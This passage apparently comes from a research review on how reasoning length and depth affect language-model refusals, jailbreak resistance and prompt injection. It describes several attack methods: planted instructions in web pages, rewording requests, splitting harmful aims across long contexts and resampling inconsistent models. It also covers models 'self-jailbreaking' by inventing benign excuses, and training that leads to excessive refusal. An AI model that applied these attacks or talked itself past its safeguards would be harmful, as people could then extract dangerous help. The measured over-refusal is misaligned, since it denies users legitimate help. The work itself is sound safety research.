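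Azizi and colleagues also added the full-depth direction to the one-loop state of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 49% to 69%. The refusal gap therefore rose from −0.170 to 0.220, whereas adding a random direction of the same length brought it only to −0.050. In the other two models, adding the full-depth direction increased both kinds of refusal but barely improved the gap. A missing refusal signal is therefore a good explanation for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking but only a partial one for the other two models.

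### Training at randomly chosen depths

Standard safety training corrects the model's output only after the final loop, so the model may not make good decisions at earlier loops. Azizi and colleagues instead corrected the output after a loop chosen at random for each training example. They trained a small set of added weights on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The mathematics problems kept the model from learning to answer everything in a line or two.

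They compared this with standard training on the same data, and with a method that weighted the loops by the exit gate's probabilities.

| Ouro-1.4B | Harmful compliance, 1 loop | Harmless requests refused, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 2 loops | Mathematics accuracy, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 0.565 | 78.3% |
| Final loop only | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 0.539 | 80.0% |
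| Weighted by exit gate | 0.9% | 92.6% | 0.066 | 0.612 | 84.2% |
| Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 0.701 | 78.3% |

All three methods nearly eliminated harmful compliance at one loop, but standard training did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Its refusal gap was smaller than the released model's and less than a third of the gap from random-loop training. When Azizi and colleagues repeated both methods with three random seeds, the one-loop gap ranged from 0.024 to 0.118 for standard training and from 0.371 to 0.520 for random-loop training.

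At one loop, the repaired model still refused 58.5% of harmless requests, and its mathematics accuracy fell from 43.3% to 30.0%. Two loops may be more practical, since the model then refused 27.5% of harmless requests, compared with 44.9% after standard training and 15.1% before any training. Full-depth accuracy matched the released model's in the main run but averaged 75.0% across the three seeds. The test had only 120 problems, so a small loss of accuracy is hard to rule out.

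On Huginn-0125, random-loop training kept compliance with harmful requests at or below 4.0% at every loop count tested. But at four loops, the model's refusal gap was 0.379, compared with 0.453 after standard training, which suggests that it refused more harmless requests. Although Geiping and colleagues had already varied the number of loops during Huginn's original training, safety training at the final loop did not carry over fully to lower loop counts.

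Wang and colleagues had less success with a related method, which averaged the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO) over all four loops. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two responses. On Ouro-1.4B, the averaged version gave harmful responses to 19.6% of plain requests on average, compared with 17.7% for ordinary DPO at the final loop.

Their own method, SafeBridge, reduced this to 3.9%. It gives later loops a few adjustable weights of their own and labels each training response as safe or unsafe. But the resulting model refused 51.6% of harmless XSTest requests at two loops, compared with 7.6% for the released model. Training at several depths therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions at each depth, and the more successful methods still refuse too many harmless requests.

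### What happened when ordinary models lost layers

Less computation might weaken refusals in any model. To check this, Azizi and colleagues removed whole layers from two ordinary models with 28 layers each. The table shows the share of each ability that remained.

| Model | Reduction | Mathematics accuracy kept | Refusal gap kept | Answers to harmful requests that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
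| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 layer removed | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 layers removed | 63% | 89% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1 layer removed | 51% | 81% | 72% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 of 4 loops | 89% | 78% | 99% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 40% | 16% | 38% |

The ordinary models lost their mathematical ability before they lost their refusals, the reverse of what happened in Ouro. In the mildest case, with one layer removed from Qwen3-1.7B, the difference between the two declines could be due to chance. The difference was statistically clear in the other two cases, but many of those models' answers were already broken. With more layers removed, the models solved almost no mathematics problems, so the comparison was no longer informative.

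This seems to conflict with the rise in harmful answers from FlexiDepth, which is also based on an ordinary model. FlexiDepth's adapters may explain the difference, because they help the model keep writing fluent, useful text without specifically preserving refusals. Ouro has a similar advantage because it learns to predict text after every loop. A model that simply loses layers has neither the adapters nor this training, so its text may become incoherent before it can give much harmful assistance.

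The tests also differed in ways that could matter. FlexiDepth chooses which layers to skip for each token, while the control removed the same layers for every token. FlexiDepth's largest increases in harmful answers were on disguised requests, but most of the harmful requests in the control were plain. Researchers could test the adapter explanation by removing the same layers with and without adapters, then giving both versions the same plain and disguised requests.

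## Reasoning about rules and resistance to adversarial prompts

If running fewer layers or loops often weakens refusals, longer thinking might strengthen them. This idea comes largely from OpenAI, which trained its o1 models to reason about written safety rules and then found that many attacks failed when the models thought for longer. Later experiments suggest that the benefit is strongest when the model has a clear rule to apply, and weak when it is unclear whether the request breaks any rule.

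### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method meant to fix two causes of unsafe answers and needless refusals: ordinary chat models have no time to work through borderline requests, and they never see the safety rules. In earlier methods, developers used the written rules only to label examples, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

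Deliberative alignment has five steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give a reasoning model safety-related requests together with the text of the relevant rules, and it writes reasoning traces that refer to those rules.
3. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the responses, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the first model on the requests, traces and answers. The model has to learn to recall the rules from memory.
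5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model rewards responses that follow the rules.

No human has to write or label the example responses. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uses a simple code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to get around its rules, and cites the rule against helping people break the law. It then refuses.

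In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the o1 models best balanced resisting the jailbreaks in StrongReject with answering the harmless requests in XSTest. OpenAI also reports that o1's training generalized well to unfamiliar kinds of safety problems.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from thinking. Unlike the other models, the o1 models had learned the text of the rules and wrote a trace before answering, and their underlying training also differed. A model that knew the rules but answered immediately might have gained some of the same benefit.

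### How reliably models learn the rules

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applied a version of the method to open models. Seven reasoning models served as teachers, writing traces with access to the safety rules. Six ordinary chat models served as students, learning from those traces without access to the rules. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses, but their students were not always safer.

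The students' decisions were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a student had answered unsafely on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too, so the students had learned to write reasoning traces but not to reach the right decision reliably.

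A user who can repeat a request benefits from this inconsistency. If each response has a 10% chance of being unsafe, ten independent tries have about a 65% chance of producing at least one unsafe response (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

In the unsafe responses, the student's internal state tended to stay closer to that of the original chat model, as if the new training had not fully changed it. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore selected, from the eight responses, the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. On three sets of harmful requests, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35%, and by 22 to 48% in students that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, this rule also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

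Sampling eight responses takes about eight times as much computation, but choosing one of the eight at random made almost no difference to how often attacks succeeded. Choosing the response the model was most certain about made attacks succeed 46 to 87% more often. This is a problem for a safety version of Conformal Thinking, which would stop the reasoning once the model was confident.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did considerably better than ordinary chat models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. A defence based on the model's confidence had worked for ordinary models but failed here because long reasoning traces made the models overconfident.

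### OpenAI's experiments with o1

To isolate the effect of thinking, researchers have to vary it within one model. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They requested different levels of reasoning effort, measured the computation each model used, and recorded how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

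Most of the tests had one clearly correct response. In the arithmetic tests, the model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. Another test involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. The model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word instead.

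In the arithmetic tests, attacks that used long runs of misleading examples succeeded less often as thinking increased, and their success rate tended towards zero for any fixed amount of attacker effort. More thinking also helped against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. The success rate of the prompt injections fell to zero in most settings.

Attack success did not always decline steadily with more thinking. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, a model that did very little thinking could not carry out the attacker's instruction. A little more thinking therefore made the attack succeed more often, and only larger amounts made it fail.

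Zaremba and colleagues also tried an unrealistically strong attack that let the attacker directly set some of the numbers representing the input inside the model. More thinking helped the model resist in nearly every task, but without limits on those numbers, the attack soon succeeded almost every time.

Forty human testers then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they were testing. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

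| Requested level of thinking | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked at this one | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, which makes an attack more laborious but doesn't prevent it. Levels 2 to 4 were almost equally hard to attack. Each percentage comes from 80 prompts, so the differences between those three levels amount to one or two prompts.

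Even at the lowest level, only 36% of the prompts that had worked at higher levels worked again. Chance probably contributed to the original successes, as it did with the inconsistent students in Pathmanathan and Huang.

### Where more thinking did not help

The results for requests that could cause real harm were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests from StrongReject with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. Safety improved almost steadily with more thinking. But when an automated attacker could reword a request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking.

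Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. The attacker soon removed any sign of bad intent, and the remaining question often had a legitimate answer. The automated grader still compared the answer with the original harmful request, so it could count an acceptable answer as a successful attack. In one case, it marked down a general account of how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. Human graders often disagreed about such answers too.

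This exception complicates the argument from uncertainty, under which unclear requests should benefit most from more thinking. Like the question about igniting fireworks, a reworded request may lack the information that would settle it, however long the model thinks. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response:

- The model can tell instructions apart from other text.
- Rules exist that cover the case.
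- The model knows those rules.
- The model can apply them to the request.

Their experiments show that extra thinking helps only with the last condition. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but still needs someone else to write it.

At every requested level of thinking except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on responses with the longest 5% of traces than on responses with traces of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. So raising the level of thinking can make a model safer on average, even if attacks succeed more often on its longest traces within a level.

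Attackers can also try to change how long a model thinks, by cutting its reasoning short or making it waste effort. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort protected OpenAI's models against one type of attack but had inconsistent or harmful effects in several others.

### Open models with forced budgets

OpenAI's effort settings only guide how much a model thinks. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used budget forcing to set the number of thinking tokens directly, from 100 to 16,000. It tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the R1, Qwen and Phi families.

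The models faced prompt injection, harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, and prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make the model reveal secret text from its instructions. The table gives approximate results for the models that Wu and colleagues use as examples.

| Test | Safe behaviour | Example model | Safe with 100 tokens | Safe with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ignores the planted instruction | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
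| Prompt extraction | Keeps the secret | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Refuses | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

The other models generally followed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B complied with about 30% of the harmful requests, so it had plenty of room to improve, but longer thinking made almost no difference in either direction.

Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to help. Another possible explanation is that the model had no clear rule to apply, however long it reasoned. In the injection and extraction tests, the prompt stated the rule, for example not to obey any other instructions in the supplied data. For harmful requests, the model had to rely on its training, which may not have taught it a clear rule. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the relevant safety rules in the prompt and repeating the experiment on Sorry-Bench.

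### How longer traces can add risk

The gains in the table are based only on the final answer. Some companies hide the reasoning trace from users, but many open models and some commercial services show it. When Wu and colleagues judged the trace instead, longer thinking made the models less safe on all three tests. For a 14-billion-parameter R1 model, the share of traces free of the injected content fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, safety fell by 20 to 40% across the models.

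A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose that, whatever the model has written so far, each new token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful. The chance that a trace of L tokens reveals it somewhere is then:

probability of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token in a visible trace has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that the trace reveals something harmful is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice, the risk per token varies and may fall almost to zero once a model has decided to refuse. But additional tokens can't remove harmful content that the trace has already revealed.

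The harm from what a reasoning trace reveals depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is lost as soon as it appears in a visible trace, even if the model is explaining why it must not reveal it. A trace can also contain usable harmful instructions when the final answer is a refusal, as Jiang and colleagues found with R1. A prompt injection usually aims to change what the model does, so mentioning the planted instruction in the trace may be harmless.

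Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't remove every risk. Some models can use software tools while they are still reasoning, so an unsafe step in the trace can have an immediate effect. In a simulation, the reasoning version of Phi-4 avoided unsafe tool use in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000. The model had no real tools, so this is only preliminary evidence. Hidden traces can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

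### The RICH hypothesis

Altered images were another exception to the OpenAI results. For a version of o1 that accepts images, the most thinking reduced the misclassification rate on a set of images altered to fool AI models only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH, which predicts that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. More thinking doesn't help a model follow a rule about an input it has misread.

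McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that process images and text. The models had no training, light training or heavy training on altered images. The attacker changed an image in small steps, within a fixed limit, until the model described it wrongly. The researchers added computation crudely, by including a correct description of the image in the prompt up to five times and telling the model to trust it. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed.

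| Training on altered images | Smaller changes: no description | Smaller changes: five repetitions | Larger changes: no description | Larger changes: five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | Attack failed | Attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The model with no such training gained almost nothing, even though the prompt contained the right answer. The lightly trained model gained 8.4 steps against smaller changes but only 2.5 against larger ones, which were further from its training. The heavily trained model gained 37.8 steps against the larger changes. These results fit the hypothesis, but repeating a description is very different from reasoning. The first copy also adds information as well as computation.

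In a second experiment on 200 altered images, accuracy rose with chains of thought from 38.0% to 44.5% in the untrained model, from 56.0% to 65.5% in the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% in the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains passed McDonald and colleagues' strict test of statistical significance, though the untrained model's gain would have passed a more common test. With only 200 images, the differences between the three gains could be due to chance. Size alone did not help much, as two models with 72 and 90 billion parameters, neither trained on altered images, gained 5.0 and 0.5 percentage points.

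In the most relevant test, McDonald and colleagues used budget forcing to make InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that accepts images, think for thousands of extra tokens. The extra thinking made the model significantly more resistant to attack only after they had lightly trained its image-processing part on altered images. They tested the same model with and without this training, so differences between model families can't explain the result.

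All this evidence concerns recognising images, and refusing harmful requests may work differently. Two large tests of prompt injection suggest that training matters more than general ability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and depended more on model family and training method than on capability. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models, also found that greater capability did not by itself make models resistant. Of the defences it tested, giving the model clearer instructions was the most effective. Neither test isolated the effect of thinking time, so they support only part of the hypothesis.

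If RICH extends to refusals, the argument from uncertainty needs a qualification, because extra thinking would help most when the right decision is not obvious but the model understands the request well enough to work it out.

### Harmful aims scattered through a long text

A harmful aim that the model must infer is a good test of this idea, because the model has all the information but the danger isn't stated. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including both reasoning models and ordinary chat models, on 100 harmful requests. They either stated each request in full or divided it into pieces that did not reveal the whole aim. They placed the text in contexts of different lengths and ended with the same neutral question each time.

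| Added background text | Safe responses, aim stated | Safe responses, aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000-token context | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000-token context | 95% | 42% |

Most of the gap appeared even without background text, so a long context makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. When the aim had to be inferred, GPT-5.2 was safe in 67 to 92% of cases, depending on the type of puzzle and the context length, compared with 10 to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures probably overstate how safe all the models are, because an automated judge scored harm from 1 to 5 and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe, so partly harmful answers counted as safe.

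The models could usually reconstruct the aim. When Fu and colleagues divided harmless aims in the same way, the three models they tested reconstructed 95 to 100% of them. GPT-OSS-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open reasoning models, reconstructed every harmless aim in the hardest puzzles with a 64,000-token context, but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones. The models' main difficulty seems to be judging the aim after they reconstruct it.

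### Whether thinking helps most when harm is inferred

More thinking made responses much safer. With no background text, the larger model, GPT-OSS-120b, responded safely to 72% of inferred harmful aims at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. With a 64,000-token context, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%. The gains were also larger for puzzles that needed more steps to solve.

Fu and colleagues examined the reasoning traces of GPT-OSS-20b to see how it went wrong. These are its results with a 16,000-token context.

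| Effort | Average trace (characters) | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Gave a warning but still complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model wrote only about 50 words of reasoning, which was enough to understand and complete the task but usually not to notice that it was harmful. Longer reasoning made this failure much less common. It helped less when the model had recognised the danger, since the share of responses that gave a warning but still complied only halved. The pattern fits the explanation that better recognition caused the improvement, but the traces can't prove it.

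Together with the flat results on Sorry-Bench, this suggests that thinking helps more when the model has to infer the harm than when the request states it. At low effort with no background text, GPT-OSS-120b had about as much room to improve on inferred aims as Qwen3-8B had on Sorry-Bench, but only GPT-OSS-120b improved with more thinking. This difference could also come from the models themselves. GPT-OSS comes from the company that developed deliberative alignment, so it may have clearer safety rules to recall when it thinks for longer.

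A fair comparison would vary effort for both stated and inferred aims in the same model, but Fu and colleagues report its effect only for inferred aims. At its standard setting, GPT-OSS-120b already responded safely to 98 to 100% of requests with stated aims, so higher effort could hardly have improved on that, though low effort might have made it worse.

The effort test also included no harmless requests. A model that became more likely to refuse any request involving a long document would show the same improvement. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the refusal gap at each level of effort, using harmless aims split up the same way.

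### Safety reminders and over-refusal

Other ways of making models more careful did increase over-refusal. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter R1 model.

| Version | Safe, aim stated | Safe, aim inferred | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

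The SafePATH and STAR-1 versions gave no unsafe responses when the harmful aim was stated. When the model had to infer the aim, 18% of SafePATH's responses and 45% of STAR-1's were unsafe. Both also refused more than a third of harmless requests. Detecting these failures required testing both harmful requests with unstated aims and harmless requests.

Fu and colleagues also added an instruction to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. They measured over-refusal on a separate set of harmless but sensitive questions.

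| Model | Safe, aim inferred: without → with reminder | Harmless questions refused: without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

For GPT-OSS-20b, the reminder seems to have helped more than high effort did, though the 97% with the reminder is an average over all context lengths, while the 76% at high effort comes only from the 16,000-token context. GPT-4.1, which writes no reasoning trace by default, improved by 56 percentage points. What a model considers may therefore matter as much as how long it thinks. The benefit of stated rules in the prompt-injection tests is consistent with this.

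With the reminder, GPT-5.2 refused almost six times as many harmless questions, and GPT-OSS-20b refused more than twice as many. GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer, but it still gave unsafe responses to about a quarter of the inferred harmful aims. Fu and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests the models refuse at each effort level, which an operator would need to know to choose between a reminder and higher effort.

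## Openly harmful requests with thinking off, on and prolonged

Longer thinking made little difference to how models responded to harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Removing thinking altogether has had a much larger effect, with several open reasoning models giving far fewer harmful responses when software made them answer immediately. But most of these experiments included no harmless requests, so they can't show whether the models made better decisions or just refused more often.

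### Three ways to change a reasoning trace

A model can answer with an empty reasoning trace, write a trace of its natural length, or continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. These conditions differ in more than length. An empty trace leaves the model nowhere to plan a harmful answer and is an unusual input for a model that has learned to reason before every answer. Budget forcing prolongs thinking by adding "Wait", which may lead the model to question what it has already written. Asking in the prompt for longer reasoning changes the request itself. The effect of removing thinking therefore doesn't predict the effect of prolonging it.

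Jiang and colleagues compared all three conditions in February 2025, using six models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For an empty trace, they opened and closed the trace with nothing in between. For a short one, they inserted a fixed sentence, written as the model's own thought, saying it could answer without thinking much. For a forced-long trace, they kept the model from ending its reasoning until they had blocked ten attempts or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

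The table shows the percentage of responses that a guard model judged safe. The 310 requests from StrongReject are openly harmful, and the 250 from WildJailbreak are disguised.

| Model size | StrongReject: empty | Short | Natural | Forced long | WildJailbreak: empty | Short | Natural | Forced long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 95.2 | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 61.2 |
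| 7B | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| 8B | 99.7 | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| 14B | 99.7 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| 32B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| 70B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

Every model was least safe when its reasoning trace ran to its natural length. Models were safest with empty traces, although short traces were equally safe on StrongReject for the two largest models. Forcing long traces made the larger models considerably safer on StrongReject but helped much less on WildJailbreak, where the four models from 7B to 32B gave only four to eight more safe responses out of 250. That difference could be due to chance.

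### Why safety does not follow length

Safety falls as the reasoning trace grows from empty to its natural length, then rises when the software forces the model to continue. Fitting a straight line to these results would hide both changes and treat the traces as if they differed only in length. Their content also differs, since the short trace is a sentence the researchers wrote and the forced-long trace contains repeated prompts to reconsider.

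Forced thinking also made the models respond less consistently to the same request. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongReject requests. With empty traces, every response was safe. With forced-long traces, 88.3% of the 70B model's responses were safe, but only 68.3% of the requests received five safe responses.

Part of the benefit of an empty trace comes from the scoring. The guard model judged the trace and answer together, and an empty trace can't contain harmful text. Since 22% of StrongReject responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, the scoring could account for a gain of about 22 percentage points. The actual gains were 44 to 76 points, so the answers must have become much safer too.

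Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on a basic safety instinct when it has no reasoning trace, and that a very long trace gives it a chance to reflect on its mistakes. They didn't test either explanation. The instinct can't come entirely from earlier safety training as a chat model, because DeepSeek built only the 70B model from a chat model and the other five from base models.

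The comparison included no harmless requests. The models are also almost two years old, and even the 70B version gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the openly harmful requests by default.

### What an empty trace costs

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered both harmful requests and ordinary test questions with empty reasoning traces. Four of them were developed from chat models, whose refusal rates provide a baseline from before reasoning training. The figures are percentages, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

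| Reasoning model | StrongReject refused: original chat model | With thinking | Empty trace | WildJailbreak refused: with thinking | Empty trace | MMLU-Pro accuracy: with thinking | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 | 37.3 | 79.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 39.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 | 46.0 | 88.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
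| R1 70B | 95.6 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 28.3 | 89.1 | 71.6 | 41.2 |
| QwQ-32B | No chat version | 95.0 | 98.3 | 10.7 | 59.7 | 72.9 | 48.2 |

Empty traces increased refusals in every model. R1 70B and QwQ-32B refused far more of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, but the other three models still refused fewer than 15% of them. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 14 to 30 percentage points in four of the five models, so an operator who removed thinking from every request would lose much of the benefit of using a reasoning model.

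These ordinary questions measure lost ability, such as wrong answers to chemistry questions, and not over-refusal. The experiment therefore does not show how often an empty trace makes a model refuse a harmless request that looks suspicious.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the R1 70B model, whose default scores were 55.3% on StrongReject and 67.2% on WildJailbreak. In Zhao, Sui and colleagues' experiment, they were 89.2% and 28.3%. The percentages aren't comparable because Jiang and colleagues counted safe responses, including their traces, while Zhao, Sui and colleagues counted refusals, and a response can be safe without being a refusal. But both groups found a large benefit from an empty trace.

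In a further test, GPT-4o condensed each reasoning trace into a summary, and the model answered from the summary. Refusals on StrongReject rose by up to 19 percentage points, but on WildJailbreak they changed by less than four points in every model. This suggests that for disguised requests, the conclusions in the trace matter more than its length. GPT-4o may also have altered the reasoning, for example by leaving out harmful details.

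### Switching thinking off in Qwen3

Most reasoning models aren't trained to answer with an empty trace, but Qwen3's developers trained it to work with thinking on or off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the two modes on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Harmful answers: thinking off | Harmful answers: thinking on | Additional harmful answers |
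|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 120 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 212 |

Thinking made all three models less safe, but the differences were much smaller than in the R1 models. One reason may be that switching thinking off in Qwen3 doesn't fully remove it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tested hybrid models of this kind and found that some reasoning leaked into their direct answers, so the "off" mode behaved like a weaker form of thinking. Qwen3 was also trained to answer directly, so its two modes may differ in what they learned as well as in how much they think.

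Mao and colleagues did not include harmless requests in this comparison. WildJailbreak consists of disguised requests, so the result also doesn't show what thinking does when the harm is obvious.

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu et al., 2025) evaluated 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. It compared thinking on and off only in the Qwen3 family. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 3 on how risky it was and, separately, on how easily someone could act on it.

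Thinking made answers riskier in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In mid-sized models, it made answers less risky and harder to act on, and it made refusals more common. It increased risk again in the largest model, Qwen3-235B. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to help whatever the consequences, in which the model treats a malicious goal as a reasonable assumption.

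The paper describes the reversal as a feature of larger models, but only one large model, Qwen3-235B, could be compared with thinking on and off. With thinking on, it explicitly refused about 20% of the requests, compared with 70% for Qwen3-30B. But in the R1 family, the full 671-billion-parameter model gave less risky answers than any of the smaller ones. Size alone therefore doesn't explain Qwen3-235B's result, and its training may be responsible.

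The two Qwen3 studies disagree about mid-sized models, and a likely reason is that their requests differed. The requests in *SafeRBench* varied by subject and severity, while those from WildJailbreak were disguised. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 4% of 50 harmful questions in their plain form, but to 84% and 92% in two disguised forms.

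Thinking might help a mid-sized model confirm that a plain request is harmful, but also give it more chance to accept the excuse in a disguised one. To test this, researchers could run the same models with thinking on and off, on plain and disguised versions of the same requests. They would also need harmless requests, which neither comparison included. The two studies also used different grading methods, so the type of request may not fully explain their different results.

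### Prompting a model to think for longer

The clearest decline with longer reasoning comes from a small pilot experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The experiment tested s1-32B, a research model that Muennighoff and colleagues built to demonstrate budget forcing, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench under three conditions.

| Reasoning | How the researchers produced it | Harmful compliance |
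|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Cut the trace down to a short placeholder | 27% |
| Natural | Let the model finish by itself | 51% |
| Extended | Asked for long, step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | 80% |

With 100 requests, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the extended condition relied on a prompt, and asking for careful step-by-step work may make a request look more like an ordinary task and encourage the model to complete it, regardless of the trace's length. In the R1 models, forcing the trace to continue made responses safer. Doing the same with s1-32B, without changing the prompt, would show whether its results differ from R1's because of the model or the method.

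Asking a model to reason doesn't always weaken its refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added the instruction "Let's think step by step" to each request given to safety-fine-tuned models from four families. Compliance with harmful requests remained low overall. The instruction had only small, mixed effects on how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful.

The s1-32B pilot included no harmless requests, and its model differs greatly from current commercial ones. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B to solve problems, and a later version, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples in science, mathematics and puzzles. Such training can weaken refusals even if none of the examples concerns safety.

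### How harmless training leads to self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied how this happens. Self-jailbreaking is their term for a model reasoning its way past its own refusals when the user has not tried to deceive it. In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model noted that this was a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. The user had said nothing to suggest this, but the model provided a plan.

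In other traces, the model assumed that a request was hypothetical, fictional or educational. Yong and Bach found that s1.1's training data contained none of the most common phrases expressing these assumptions, so the model had not simply copied them from the examples.

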